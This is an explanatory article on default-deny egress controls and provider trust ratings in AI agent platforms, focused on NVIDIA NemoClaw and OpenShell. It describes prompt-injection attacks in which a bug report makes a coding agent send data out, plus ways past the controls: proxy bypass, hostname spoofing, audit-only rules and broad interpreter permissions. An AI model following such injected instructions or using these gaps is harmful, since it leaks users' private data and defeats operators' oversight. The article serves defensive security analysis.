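# Default-deny networking and provider trust ratings in AI agent platforms

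## What an agent sends out, and why platforms restrict it

An AI agent is a program that runs the commands a language model writes and returns the results to the model, so that the model can carry out a task. Most agents need a network connection to be useful, but the same connection that downloads a software package can also send out a password. Companies that build agent platforms have therefore begun to control outbound traffic, often by allowing connections only to destinations that the company or the user has listed. Some also rate the companies that supply the model and the tools.

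### The parts of an agent platform

An agent platform joins a model to a loop, a set of tools and a sandbox. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each model call also includes the earlier conversation, which Codex compresses once it grows long enough.

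The sandbox is a confined environment in which the operating system limits which files commands can touch and which connections they can open. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) treats each limit as dependent on the other. The sandbox may not cover every tool. In Codex, according to Bolin, it applies only to OpenAI's shell tool. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, must enforce their own limits.

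### The traffic of one coding task

Suppose a developer maintains a public project on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported. The developer's machine also holds private code and a few access keys. Even this small job produces several kinds of egress, meaning network traffic that leaves the environment where the agent runs.

Unless the model runs locally, every round of the agent's loop sends a request to the model provider, the party that runs the model or relays calls to it. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists all user prompts and model outputs among the data sent by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Because the loop adds tool output to the prompt, a file the agent opens usually goes to the provider too.

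The agent then fetches the bug report and the code from GitHub, and later uploads its fix. To run the project's tests, it may download packages from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). It may look something up on the web or call an MCP server, and the tool provider (the party that supplies the connector or server) receives whatever the call contains. Before Claude Code's web tool fetches a page, it also sends the page's hostname to Anthropic to be checked against a blocklist.

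Some of an agent's traffic serves its vendor more than the user's task. When Claude Code uses Anthropic's API, it sends usage metrics to Anthropic and error logs to Sentry, an outside error-tracking company, by default. Anthropic states that the metrics include no code or file paths, and users can turn off both the metrics and the error logs. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* also lists hosts for sign-in, updates and release notes. A company that wants to restrict the agent's network access has to decide whether to allow each of these destinations, and the agent would not work if the company blocked them all.

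### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

A stranger wrote the bug report in this task. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* uses a similar report to explain the danger. The report asks the reader to run a short script and post the output. Codex reads the report and runs the script, which sends the project's latest commit message to an outside web server. Leaking one commit message does little harm, but a script could send out an access key in the same way.

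Prompt injection means putting instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Exfiltration means sending data to someone who should not have it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with an older attack on databases, traces prompt injection to how language models take in text. The user's request and the outside content end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by their origin. Willison distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to persuade the model to produce something forbidden. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, even though it puts their own users' data at risk.

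Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to make it send out its user's private data. The attack fails if any one of the three is missing. Users can easily create this combination by accident, since MCP encourages them to mix tools from different sources. A single tool can also provide all three. Willison cites GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed what it had read.

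How often these attacks succeed now depends a good deal on the model and the checks around it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, where a classifier reviews each action before it runs. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable review mode, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. These results are real progress, but the testers had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker can tune an attack to the model in use. Apollo Research, a safety organization, built attacks specifically to find the classifier's gaps, and 7% of them still got past it after Anthropic had strengthened it.

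Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, asked in August 2026 for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such classifier could catch a package whose ordinary-looking test instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

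Asking a person to approve each action is a weak substitute for network restrictions. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine prompts, and the refusal rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Private data is often the reason for using an agent, and an agent that reads nothing from outside can do little. Of the trifecta's three parts, Willison considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began to reach personal accounts in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits outbound requests but does not try to keep malicious instructions out of what the model reads. Such a network rule does not depend on the model recognizing an attack, but it also does not prevent damage inside the sandbox, such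 as deleted files or bad code.

### One request, step by step

To read the bug report, the agent sends a GET request, the web's standard method for fetching data, to api.github.com. The request's path names the project and the report.

Under default deny, the platform blocks every outbound connection unless a rule allows it. These rules form the allowlist, which names hosts and sometimes methods, paths or the programs that may use them. If api.github.com is not on the list, a request to it fails, or the platform asks the user whether to allow it. A default-allowed endpoint is a host that the vendor includes in the initial list.

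An egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox through which all outbound traffic must pass, usually applies the list. Many programs will use a proxy if a setting specifies one, but a few lines of code can ignore the setting and connect directly, as simedw shows in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*. To prevent this, simedw, an engineer at the AI company V7, adds firewall rules that accept traffic from the sandbox to the proxy's address and port and drop everything else.

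The agent's request reaches the proxy in encrypted form. What the proxy can check from there depends on the kind of control:

- **Connection-level control (L4).** The proxy checks the host and port, here api.github.com and 443, then passes the encrypted traffic along without reading it. The label refers to layer 4, the transport layer, in the standard model of networking.
- **Request-level control (L7).** The proxy decrypts the traffic, checks each request's method and path, encrypts it again and forwards it. The label refers to layer 7, the application layer.

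The decryption step is TLS termination, after TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It works only if programs in the sandbox accept a certificate that the proxy issues, so the operator has to install that certificate where each program looks for it. The reward for this trouble is a much finer rule. Suppose one operator allows any connection to api.github.com on port 443, while another allows only GET requests under the path of the developer's own public project:

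| What the agent attempts | Connection-level rule | Request-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a different, private project | Allowed | Blocked |
| Post a private file as a public comment | Allowed | Blocked |
| Delete a repository | Allowed | Blocked |
| Connect to an unlisted host | Blocked | Blocked |

GitHub may still refuse some of these requests for lack of permission, but the proxy will let them through under the connection-level rule. Connection-level control is also weak when the proxy relies on the hostname the client supplies. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that code in the sandbox can potentially present an allowed hostname and reach a different host behind it.

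Platforms combine request inspection with connection-level control. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, ships ready-made rules for the PyPI and npm package registries. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, the PyPI rule inspects requests and permits only GET and HEAD (a GET that returns only headers), which blocks publishing. The broader npm rule uses connection-level control for compatibility with the software npm runs on, so the proxy does not check methods or paths.

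A proxy can decrypt traffic without restricting it. OpenShell, the layer beneath NemoClaw that enforces its rules, decrypts web traffic by default, even for hosts that have no request rules. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that for these hosts, the proxy then confirms that the request matches the destination and allows any method and path. An agent can still send data to a host under a GET-only rule, because the address in a GET request can contain data.

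Reading a private project or uploading the fix requires a credential, typically a secret token. A credential broker keeps the credential away from the agent by adding it to requests outside the sandbox. In the setup that simedw describes, the agent holds a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential on the way out. Docker's *Credentials* documents a similar proxy, which matches requests by domain and adds the credential to them. A prompt-injected agent cannot leak the credential because it never holds it, but it can still make any request for which the broker will supply one. Anthropic's broker for Claude Code on the web restricts these requests further by also checking what the agent is doing, for example that it uploads code only to the configured branch.

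Anthropic warns that an agent can still send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist, and NVIDIA describes each allowed endpoint as a potential exfiltration path.

### Where an agent may connect, and whom the user trusts

An allowlist specifies which hosts the agent may reach, but not how far to trust the party behind each one. That trust matters a great deal for the model provider, which receives the prompts, the answers and much of what the agent has read. No egress rule can prevent this without also cutting off the model, so whether to trust the provider depends on how long it keeps the data, who else can see it, and whether it passes the call to another company.

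NemoClaw uses the word "tier" for both network policies and provider trust ratings, which can be confusing. A policy tier is a preset list of allowed hosts, not a rating of a company. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lists four: Restricted, which adds no defaults to a short baseline; Balanced, which adds package registries and similar development services; Open, which adds messaging and office services; and Personal, which lets every program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on the two standard web ports.

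A provider trust tier, by contrast, is a rating or class for how far a model or tool provider should be trusted. Under the heading "Provider Trust Tiers", NVIDIA rates OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini "High" and says that trust in a custom endpoint depends on the proxy or gateway behind it. Provider trust tiers are largely independent of policy tiers. A user on the Restricted policy tier can still send every prompt to a custom endpoint run by a stranger. Under the Personal tier, an agent can send files almost anywhere on the web, even if the user has chosen a highly rated provider.

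## NVIDIA NemoClaw: how outbound connections are denied by default

OpenShell is the software that enforces NemoClaw's rules, and NVIDIA also publishes it separately for use with other agents. What a NemoClaw agent can reach depends on how OpenShell checks connections and which permissions NemoClaw gives the agent.

### OpenClaw, OpenShell and NemoClaw

NVIDIA's *Ecosystem* divides the stack into three parts. OpenClaw is the assistant, including its tools and memory, and runs inside a sandbox. OpenShell creates that sandbox and enforces rules on its network, files and processes. NemoClaw configures both in a single setup process, which NVIDIA calls onboarding, using sandbox rules that NVIDIA has chosen. NemoClaw can also set up other agents, such as LangChain's Deep Agents Code.

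A user can build an OpenClaw sandbox without NemoClaw by using an OpenShell community package that has its own policy. NVIDIA says NemoClaw's policy is more restrictive. NemoClaw also removes compilers and netcat, a general-purpose connection tool, from the sandbox.

NVIDIA's *Which AI agent runtime blocks all outbound network connections by default* (2026) promotes OpenShell as blocking every outbound connection that no policy entry declares. That is accurate, but NemoClaw comes with several entries that NVIDIA has already declared, so default deny in a NemoClaw sandbox means that OpenShell blocks everything except the connections declared in those entries and any the operator adds.

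The agent cannot edit this list because the network policy sits outside the sandbox, but it can change its own configuration files, including the settings that choose a model. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to rely on OpenShell's policy and credential handling, not the agent's configuration, as the security boundary. Operators can change the network rules while the sandbox runs, but they must recreate it to change most file and process rules.

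NemoClaw has been in early preview since March 16, 2026, and it changes often. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) list five releases between October 6 and October 15.

### How OpenShell checks a connection

The firewall rules that simedw recommends keep programs from bypassing the proxy. OpenShell goes further on Docker and Podman, two common systems for running containers, by turning off the container's networking and leaving a private channel to a supervisor process outside. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, it has no network device. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the block depends on the cluster's networking software, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that the software enforces the rules.

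A program that ignores the proxy settings therefore still has to go through the supervisor. However, NVIDIA's *Customize the Sandbox Network Policy* advises against using host.docker.internal, Docker's name for the machine that runs the container, to reach services on that machine. The address bypasses OpenShell's policy and may not work anyway.

The supervisor compares each connection attempt with the policy. The proxy refuses the connection unless a single policy entry matches the destination host, the port and the program making the connection.

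To identify the program, OpenShell reads the Linux kernel's record of which file the process is running. It does not rely on the command-line name, because a program can set that itself. The first time OpenShell encounters a program, it also computes a SHA-256 hash of the file, which is a fingerprint of its contents. If someone later replaces the file, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell denies the connection.

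This method, called trust on first use, detects later changes to a file but does not verify that the original was genuine. NemoClaw reduces that risk by making the system folders read-only, so an agent cannot easily replace a program such as git before its first use.

Program rules have two weaknesses that matter more in everyday use. The first is that OpenShell also accepts a connection if a listed program started the process making it, directly or through other programs. Software often connects to the network through helper programs, so a stricter rule would break many tools. But OpenClaw starts the commands that its model writes, so an entry that lists OpenClaw may also cover those commands.

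The other weakness concerns programs that run scripts. In a Deep Agents sandbox, OpenShell attributes calls to the search service Tavily to the Python interpreter. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Controls, Risks, and Posture Profiles* acknowledges that permission to call Tavily therefore extends to all the Python code that the managed interpreter runs, whoever wrote it. The same reasoning applies to Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser and appears in several NemoClaw entries.

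**The internal-address guard.** A permitted hostname can still be dangerous because whoever controls the domain can point it at an address inside the operator's own network. After the policy allows a connection, the proxy looks up the host's IP address and checks it separately. It always refuses addresses that refer to the machine itself and link-local addresses, which work only on the immediate network. The link-local range includes the address where many cloud servers collect their own credentials.

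OpenShell allows connections to other private addresses when an entry in the operator's policy names the exact host or lists the permitted address range. A wildcard entry, which covers many hosts, allows private addresses only if it lists such a range.

If the entry has request rules, the proxy also checks each request against them and returns a 403 ("forbidden") error if the request breaks them. Ordinary request rules check the method and path, but NVIDIA also supports other rules for particular kinds of traffic. An MCP rule, for instance, can name the individual tools that an agent may call. GraphQL, a query language for web services, has its own rules because its requests state the operation in the body. A harmless lookup and a deletion can use the same method and path, so an ordinary rule would treat them alike.

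By default, OpenShell's proxy logs requests that break an entry's method and path rules but still forwards them. It blocks them only if the entry is set to "enforce". NVIDIA recommends the default audit mode for testing a new rule before switching to enforcement. If an operator writes a custom GET-only rule and forgets to switch, the proxy will log forbidden uploads but let them through. NVIDIA's sample command for adding a host to a NemoClaw sandbox sets the new entry to enforce.

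### The baseline for OpenClaw

NemoClaw applies a baseline policy to every sandbox, whichever tier the user selects. The table compares the current baseline for OpenClaw with the one in NemoClaw 0.0.12, an early release in the preview that began in March 2026. The current column dates from October 12, 2026 or later, because NVIDIA's current reference includes connections to model providers that were added in version 0.0.133, released that day. All entries use port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

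| Host | Current baseline | Version 0.0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| integrate.api.nvidia.com (NVIDIA's model service) | OpenClaw; POST to model and embedding paths, GET to model lists | Same rules, but also open to Claude Code; a second NVIDIA host, inference-api.nvidia.com, in the same entry |
| clawhub.ai | OpenClaw and Node; GET and POST | Same |
| openclaw.ai | OpenClaw and Node; GET and POST | Same |
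| catalog.openclaw.ai | OpenClaw and Node; GET only | Not listed |
| docs.openclaw.ai | OpenClaw; GET only | Same |
| registry.npmjs.org (the npm registry) | OpenClaw, to install plugins; GET only | OpenClaw, npm and Node; GET only |
| api.anthropic.com | Not listed | Claude Code; POST to model paths |
| statsig.anthropic.com (telemetry) | Not listed | Claude Code; POST |
| sentry.io (error reports) | Not listed | Claude Code; GET only |

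The clearest change is that NVIDIA removed three hosts that served Claude Code from the baseline of every OpenClaw sandbox. In version 0.0.12 the baseline allowed them, though only for the Claude Code program. NVIDIA has since moved Claude Code's hosts into an optional preset, a ready-made group of rules, for people who install Claude Code inside the sandbox. Operators who never use Claude Code no longer have to allow its telemetry.

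Anthropic's API also becomes reachable if the user selects Anthropic as the model provider, because NemoClaw then adds a rule for Anthropic's host. It does the same for OpenAI, Google and some other providers. These rules limit which programs can connect and which request methods and paths they can use, and OpenShell supplies the credential outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's own model service gets a similar rule, which permits only listing the models and sending chat requests. The broader NVIDIA entry in the table remains for compatibility. Some setups, including many local models, instead use inference.local, an internal address from which OpenShell forwards model calls.

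Some request rules are much stricter than others. The rule for the documentation site allows only GET, which is enough for a host that the agent only needs to read. But the rule for clawhub.ai, a marketplace for add-on skills, allows GET and POST on any path. OpenShell decrypts and checks each request to clawhub.ai, but the rule would still let an agent send almost any content there. Whether an attacker could retrieve it depends on what the site does with it, which the proxy cannot control.

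The baseline also depends on the agent. OpenClaw's baseline omits GitHub, and an operator has to apply a preset to add it. For Deep Agents Code, NVIDIA includes full access to github.com and api.github.com and read access to the Python package registry. Python is one of the permitted programs, so scripts the agent writes can use these hosts. The baseline stays in place under every tier, including Restricted, so two users who both choose Restricted can have quite different exposure if they run different agents.

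An operator can remove individual baseline entries, except the one that carries managed model traffic. Before removing an entry, NemoClaw lists the features that depend on it and requires confirmation. NVIDIA does not support features that stop working as a result.

None of these rules cover what NemoClaw's own tools send from outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say that since version 0.0.136, the installer and supported commands have tried by default to send anonymous records of completed operations to an NVIDIA test server. The records include details such as model and policy choices. Users can turn off this reporting with a setting, but blocking NVIDIA's hosts in the sandbox policy would not stop it.

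### Policy tiers and the default setting

During NemoClaw onboarding, the user chooses a policy tier, which adds presets to the baseline. Unlike the three tiers below, the Personal tier replaces the web rules instead of adding to them.

| Tier | Presets added to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Restricted | None by default |
| Balanced | npm; PyPI; Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models; Homebrew, a package manager; a web search service if the user selects one |
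| Open | Everything in Balanced, with a broader Homebrew rule; weather and reference services; Slack, Discord, Telegram, WeChat, WhatsApp, Teams, Jira and Outlook |

The main risk of the package presets is that the agent may install malicious software. The messaging and office presets add other ways for data to leave. The Slack preset lets the agent post to any channel its token can access, and the Jira preset lets it write to project issues and comments. The Outlook preset gives the agent access to email. An inbox contains private data and messages from strangers, so an agent that can also send email has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta through one service.

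Even the Open tier does not include the GitHub preset. The Homebrew presets still allow some connections to GitHub, because Homebrew downloads files from there. Since version 0.0.130, the Balanced tier has limited Homebrew's programs to GET and HEAD requests on raw.githubusercontent.com, the host that serves individual files from GitHub projects. Sandboxes that already had the broader permission keep it after a NemoClaw update until the operator removes the old preset and applies the new one.

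After choosing a tier, the user can add or remove presets and, for many of them, switch between read-only and read-write access. NemoClaw may also add presets that aren't part of the tier. Under Balanced and Open, for example, it adds one that lets OpenClaw fetch model prices so that the agent can record its costs. The tier alone therefore doesn't determine what a sandbox can reach, but an operator can check this by inspecting the running policy.

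Balanced is the default tier, and NemoClaw selects it without prompting the user in an automated installation where no tier is specified. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's security guide, however, described a profile without presets as "Locked-Down (Default)" and told users who wanted it to "Keep all defaults and do not add presets." At about the same time, the policy reference listed Balanced as the default. A user following this advice who accepted every suggestion during onboarding would have received the npm, PyPI, Hugging Face and Homebrew presets while believing that the sandbox was locked down.

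The two uses of "default" probably referred to different stages. The guide's diagram showed the sandbox with only the baseline, before the operator applied any presets. Onboarding adds the Balanced presets to that baseline before the user starts work. The phrase "keep all defaults" doesn't make this distinction clear, so someone setting up an always-on assistant could reasonably misread it.

NVIDIA has since corrected the guide. The profile is now called simply "Locked-Down", and NVIDIA instructs users to select Restricted, because onboarding defaults to Balanced, and to decline web search, because enabling it adds a search preset even under Restricted. Balanced is therefore the relevant setting for assessing NemoClaw's default security, and it allows considerably more than the baseline table suggests.

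### Three requests under the policy

Suppose that a developer runs OpenClaw to fix the bug from the earlier example, and that the bug report contains hidden instructions.

The instructions tell the agent to send a file to the attacker's server. When the agent runs a command to connect, the supervisor finds no entry for the host, so OpenShell blocks the connection, logs it and shows it to the operator as a pending request. The file stays in the sandbox unless the operator approves the host or the agent finds another way to send it.

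The developer has applied the GitHub preset, which lets only git connect to github.com. The agent tries to reach the same site with curl, a common tool for sending web requests. OpenShell denies the connection because neither curl nor any of the programs that started it matches the preset, even though the host and port do.

This rule stops improvised scripts from using the permission intended for git. It does little against an attack that uses git itself, because git can upload files and the preset gives the agent read and write access to repositories. If the agent legitimately needs curl, NVIDIA recommends adding it to the entry. Removing the program restriction would let every process in the sandbox connect.

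**An npm download under Balanced.** The project's tests need a JavaScript package, so the agent runs npm, which connects to registry.npmjs.org. The host and port match the preset, which also lists npm, Yarn (a similar tool) and Node as permitted programs. OpenShell then passes the traffic through without checking the method or path. NVIDIA explains that npm's networking code on Node 22 needs an uninterrupted tunnel through the proxy, which inspecting requests would break.

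The proxy therefore cannot distinguish a download from an upload, so it cannot block publishing the way it does for PyPI. Publishing a package still requires a credential that the registry accepts, either one in the sandbox or one supplied by an attacker.

The exception also affects OpenClaw's baseline entry for the npm registry, which normally allows only GET. The OpenShell version that NemoClaw uses requires overlapping entries to share one connection mode, so NemoClaw switches OpenClaw's entry to pass-through while the npm preset is active. The entry's list of permitted programs stays the same, and removing the preset restores the GET-only rule. Because Balanced includes the npm preset, the GET-only rule in the baseline table is not in force on a default installation.

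Version 0.0.12 allowed only GET requests from the three programs that could reach npm. NVIDIA has since removed two of those programs from the baseline, but the default tier, which is separate from the baseline, now gives npm and Node broader access than the old baseline did.

Inspecting npm traffic would not make the downloaded packages safe, either. A malicious package arrives through an ordinary GET request, and any JavaScript it contains may run under Node. If that code then connected to clawhub.ai or back to the npm registry, the connection would pass OpenShell's program rule, because the rule identifies Node but not whose code Node is running.

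### How long an approval lasts

The operator reviews blocked requests in a terminal display on the machine that runs OpenShell. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* explains that each pending request shows the host, port and program, plus the method and path if available. The operator can approve or reject each request, or approve all pending requests at once after a confirmation prompt. The low refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment is a good reason to avoid approving requests in bulk.

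An approval can permit much more than the request that prompted it. NVIDIA gives the example of a content delivery network, a service that hosts files for many unrelated customers. If the operator approves the network's domain so that the agent can fetch one file, the agent can also fetch anything else on that domain.

NVIDIA's descriptions of how long this permission lasts have not been consistent:

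- In an answer dated April 28, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) stated that approved hosts remain allowed until the sandbox stops. An older edition of the approval instructions used the same wording.
- By June 12, NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026) stated that approvals survive a restart and reset only when the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox.
- The current security guides for NemoClaw and OpenShell agree with the June description, and call an approval a "durable revision" of the policy.
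- The current policy reference still describes approval as lasting "for the session". The current approval instructions use similar words, but then explain that approved hosts remain for the life of the sandbox instance.

The June description is safer to rely on because the current security guides state it explicitly and the approval instructions are compatible with it. Under that description, a "session" lasts as long as the sandbox, which could be months for an always-on assistant. An operator who took it to mean a single conversation, or the time until the next restart, would leave hosts open without realizing it.

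NemoClaw users can rebuild a sandbox, rather than destroy and recreate it, to move it to a newer version of the agent's software. NVIDIA states that a rebuild keeps the current network policy, including changes made through the approval display. Cloning a sandbox does the same. An approval that an operator gave for one afternoon's work can therefore remain in effect after a software update and also apply in a copy of the sandbox.

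For a host that the agent needs regularly, NVIDIA recommends writing a policy entry with specific programs and paths. For a single request, it recommends approval, which leaves the baseline for future sandboxes unchanged. However, the approval remains in effect after the request. An operator can withdraw it by editing the running policy, or by destroying the sandbox and repeating onboarding.

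## NVIDIA NemoClaw: how model providers are rated

In NemoClaw, an agent's model calls leave the sandbox by a separate route, and OpenShell holds the keys for it. NVIDIA also publishes a short table of trust ratings to help users choose a provider.

### How a model call leaves the sandbox

With some providers, the agent never calls the provider's own address. It calls inference.local, a local address that OpenShell makes available inside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* and NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describe the steps:

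1. A program in the sandbox sends a model request to inference.local. It needs no real key.
2. OpenShell checks the request against the patterns that the chosen provider supports, such as a request for its list of models, and denies anything else.
3. OpenShell applies the model that the operator has configured and adds the provider's real key.
4. OpenShell forwards the request to the provider and, by default, allows 60 seconds for the call.

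OpenShell applies the operator's choice of model, so an agent cannot reach a different provider through inference.local by editing its own configuration files. As NVIDIA described the service in March 2026, all sandboxes on a gateway share one provider and model behind inference.local. An operator who points that address at an unfamiliar server to test one agent therefore also redirects the other agents' model calls.

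NVIDIA has since moved many providers to an arrangement in which the agent sends its call to the provider's real address with a placeholder key, which OpenShell replaces on the way out. In October, according to NemoClaw's guide for Hermes, another agent NemoClaw can set up, NVIDIA's own service and the other built-in cloud providers worked this way, while custom and local models stayed on inference.local. By November, most new custom endpoints and some new local models had moved as well.

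Neither route gives the agent the key, but the newer one lets the sandbox reach the provider's host. This weakens one of NVIDIA's (2026) reasons for recommending inference.local in June, which was that the baseline policy did not include the provider's public host. NVIDIA reasoned that even something stolen inside the sandbox could not reach the provider directly. That argument did not apply to NVIDIA's own model service, whose host was in OpenClaw's baseline in version 0.0.12 and is still there. For providers on the newer route, the protection now comes from each provider's rule, which limits programs, methods and paths.

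### Why NVIDIA keeps provider hosts off the allowlist

NVIDIA tells operators not to add a model provider's host to the network policy themselves. If an operator tried to fix a failed model call by allowing api.openai.com, OpenShell would check direct calls to that host only against the network policy and wouldn't add an API key. For the calls to work, someone would have to put a real key in the sandbox, where a prompt-injected agent could read it and send it elsewhere.

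The entry would also let the agent use a key it had stolen or found in code, and NemoClaw would not track the usage. If the key came from an attacker, the prompts would go to the attacker's account. The provider's trust rating doesn't help with this, because the provider is the same company whichever key the agent uses.

The optional Claude Code preset is an exception because Claude Code uses its own credentials. NVIDIA warns against using the preset for NemoClaw's own model calls.

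The advice has little effect under the Personal tier. OpenShell still keeps the managed key outside the sandbox, but the tier's open web access lets the agent use any other key it has to reach any cloud provider directly.

### The provider trust table

NVIDIA's "Provider Trust Tiers" cover six options. The fifth, Ollama, is a program that runs models on the user's own computer. Cloud providers charge by the token, a small unit of text.

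| Provider | Trust level | Cost | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Endpoints | High; NVIDIA hosts it on build.nvidia.com | Charge per token; an unattended agent can run up a bill | NVIDIA's infrastructure processes requests |
| OpenAI | High; commercial API | Same | OpenAI's data policies apply |
| Anthropic | High; commercial API | Same | Anthropic's data policies apply |
| Google Gemini | High; commercial API | Same | Google's data policies apply |
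| Local Ollama | Self-hosted; no data leaves the machine | No charge per token, but uses the owner's hardware | Stays local |
| Custom compatible endpoint | Varies with the proxy or gateway | Varies | Depends on the operator |

The table gives almost no criteria. NVIDIA rates itself "High" because of the site that hosts its service, and bases the other three ratings on the fact that those providers are commercial APIs. Many companies sell model access through a commercial API, including small resellers that few users would trust with private code. NVIDIA sets no standard for how long a provider may keep prompts, whether it may train on them, or which of its staff can read them. It sensibly tells users to review each cloud provider's data policies, but that leaves the assessment to them.

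The entries also do not form a scale. No provider has a medium or low rating, "self-hosted" describes where a model runs, and "varies" is not a rating. A user considering a cloud company that is not in the table cannot work out how NVIDIA would rate it.

NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the ratings, since it rates its own service, NVIDIA Endpoints. The "High" rating may well be fair, but NVIDIA's recommendations favor the service more than the ratings support. It recommends NVIDIA Endpoints for general use, as a balance of capability and trust, and either NVIDIA Endpoints or local Ollama for a locked-down assistant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also rated "High", but NVIDIA recommends them for neither use and does not explain why.

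The ratings are advice, and NVIDIA's guide does not connect any of them to a rule that OpenShell applies. The guide also describes the locked-down and other profiles as guidance, "not separate policy files." NemoClaw routes each model call based on the kind of provider and how the user set it up, not on the provider's rating.

The gateway distinguishes little between companies, as the settings for a local model show. In NVIDIA's *Configure Inference Routing*, the operator registers such a model under the type "openai" and gives it a different address. The type refers to the request format, which many other servers also accept. OpenShell will protect the key for any of these servers and send it the user's prompts, whoever runs it.

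**Experimental providers.** On most machines, NemoClaw hides two ways of running a model locally during onboarding unless the user turns on a separate setting, NEMOCLAW_EXPERIMENTAL=1. One is NIM, NVIDIA's packaged model server. The other is a version of vLLM, an open-source model server, that NemoClaw installs and manages on an ordinary Linux machine. NVIDIA has not fully validated either and advises against using them for always-on assistants, because a setup mistake can cause failed calls or unexpected behavior.

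This gate concerns reliability. Some of NVIDIA's own desktop machines offer managed vLLM without the experimental setting, and a vLLM server that is already running appears in ordinary onboarding because the user has to select it deliberately. The effect on privacy is a little odd, because NemoClaw hides two options that would keep prompts on the user's machine, one of them made by NVIDIA, but offers a custom endpoint run by a stranger without the setting.

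### Four questions about a provider

A single rating is hard to interpret because trust in a model provider involves several separate questions. For an agent, four especially useful ones are who sees the data, who can alter the answers that become actions, who holds the key, and who bears the cost. The answers differ considerably among the three kinds of provider in NVIDIA's table.

| Question | Cloud provider | Local model | Custom endpoint |
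|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data? | The provider, under its policies | Whoever controls the machine | The operator and any company it forwards calls to |
| Who can alter the answers? | The provider | Whoever made the model or controls the machine | The operator and any company behind it |
| Who holds the key? | OpenShell, outside the sandbox | Often there is no key | OpenShell holds the key to the endpoint; a relay has its own key for the next company |
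| Who bears the cost? | The user, per token | The owner of the hardware | Depends on the arrangement |

NVIDIA's table covers data and cost, and the rest of its guide discusses keys at length, but the table has no column for who can alter the model's answers. This matters much more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent program runs the commands in those answers. Someone who controls the answers can return a command directly instead of hiding instructions in a bug report. OpenShell's method and path rules would not catch an altered answer, since they check the outgoing request. The sandbox's other rules would still limit what the command could do.

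With **a cloud provider**, the user relies on the provider's contract and conduct for both the data and the answers. OpenShell keeps the key from the agent, but the agent can still spend the user's money with it. An agent hijacked by prompt injection, or stuck in a loop, can keep sending valid requests through the approved route, and NVIDIA warns that unattended agents can accumulate charges. A spending limit on the user's account with the provider would address this more directly than a trust rating does.

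The clearest advantage of a local model is that it protects data. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Tool for Ensuring an AI Coding Agent Cannot* (2026) recommends a local model as a way to keep code on the user's own network. There may also be no key to protect, because some servers do not require one. NVIDIA suggests using a dummy value for those servers.

The user still has to trust whoever trained the model or modified it before the download. The local server also needs protection, because other machines or programs might otherwise be able to use it. When NemoClaw uses a copy of Ollama running on Windows, NVIDIA requires the server to accept connections only from the same computer and to reject requests that name an unrecognized host.

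The rating for a **custom endpoint**, "Varies," is accurate but covers very different cases. A company's internal gateway might keep better records than a public API and enforce stricter rules. A stranger who runs a cheap relay can read every prompt, and a dishonest one can change the answers. OpenShell hides the endpoint's key from the agent but has to send it to the endpoint, so the operator gets whatever key the user enters, even one that also works elsewhere. The user needs to know who runs the endpoint and which company's model answers the calls, but NemoClaw cannot determine either from the request format.

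### What a local model leaves open

Suppose the developer from the earlier example worries about sending private code to a cloud provider and switches OpenClaw to a model running in Ollama. The cloud provider no longer receives the prompts, but the local model still reads the stranger's bug report, including its hidden instructions.

If the model follows those instructions, its commands run in the same sandbox and can reach the same allowed hosts, including clawhub.ai and, under the Balanced tier, the npm registry. "No data leaves the machine" is therefore true only of the model calls. NVIDIA's April 2026 answer on code theft also relies on egress policy to block the agent's other outside connections, but the agent can still reach the allowed hosts.

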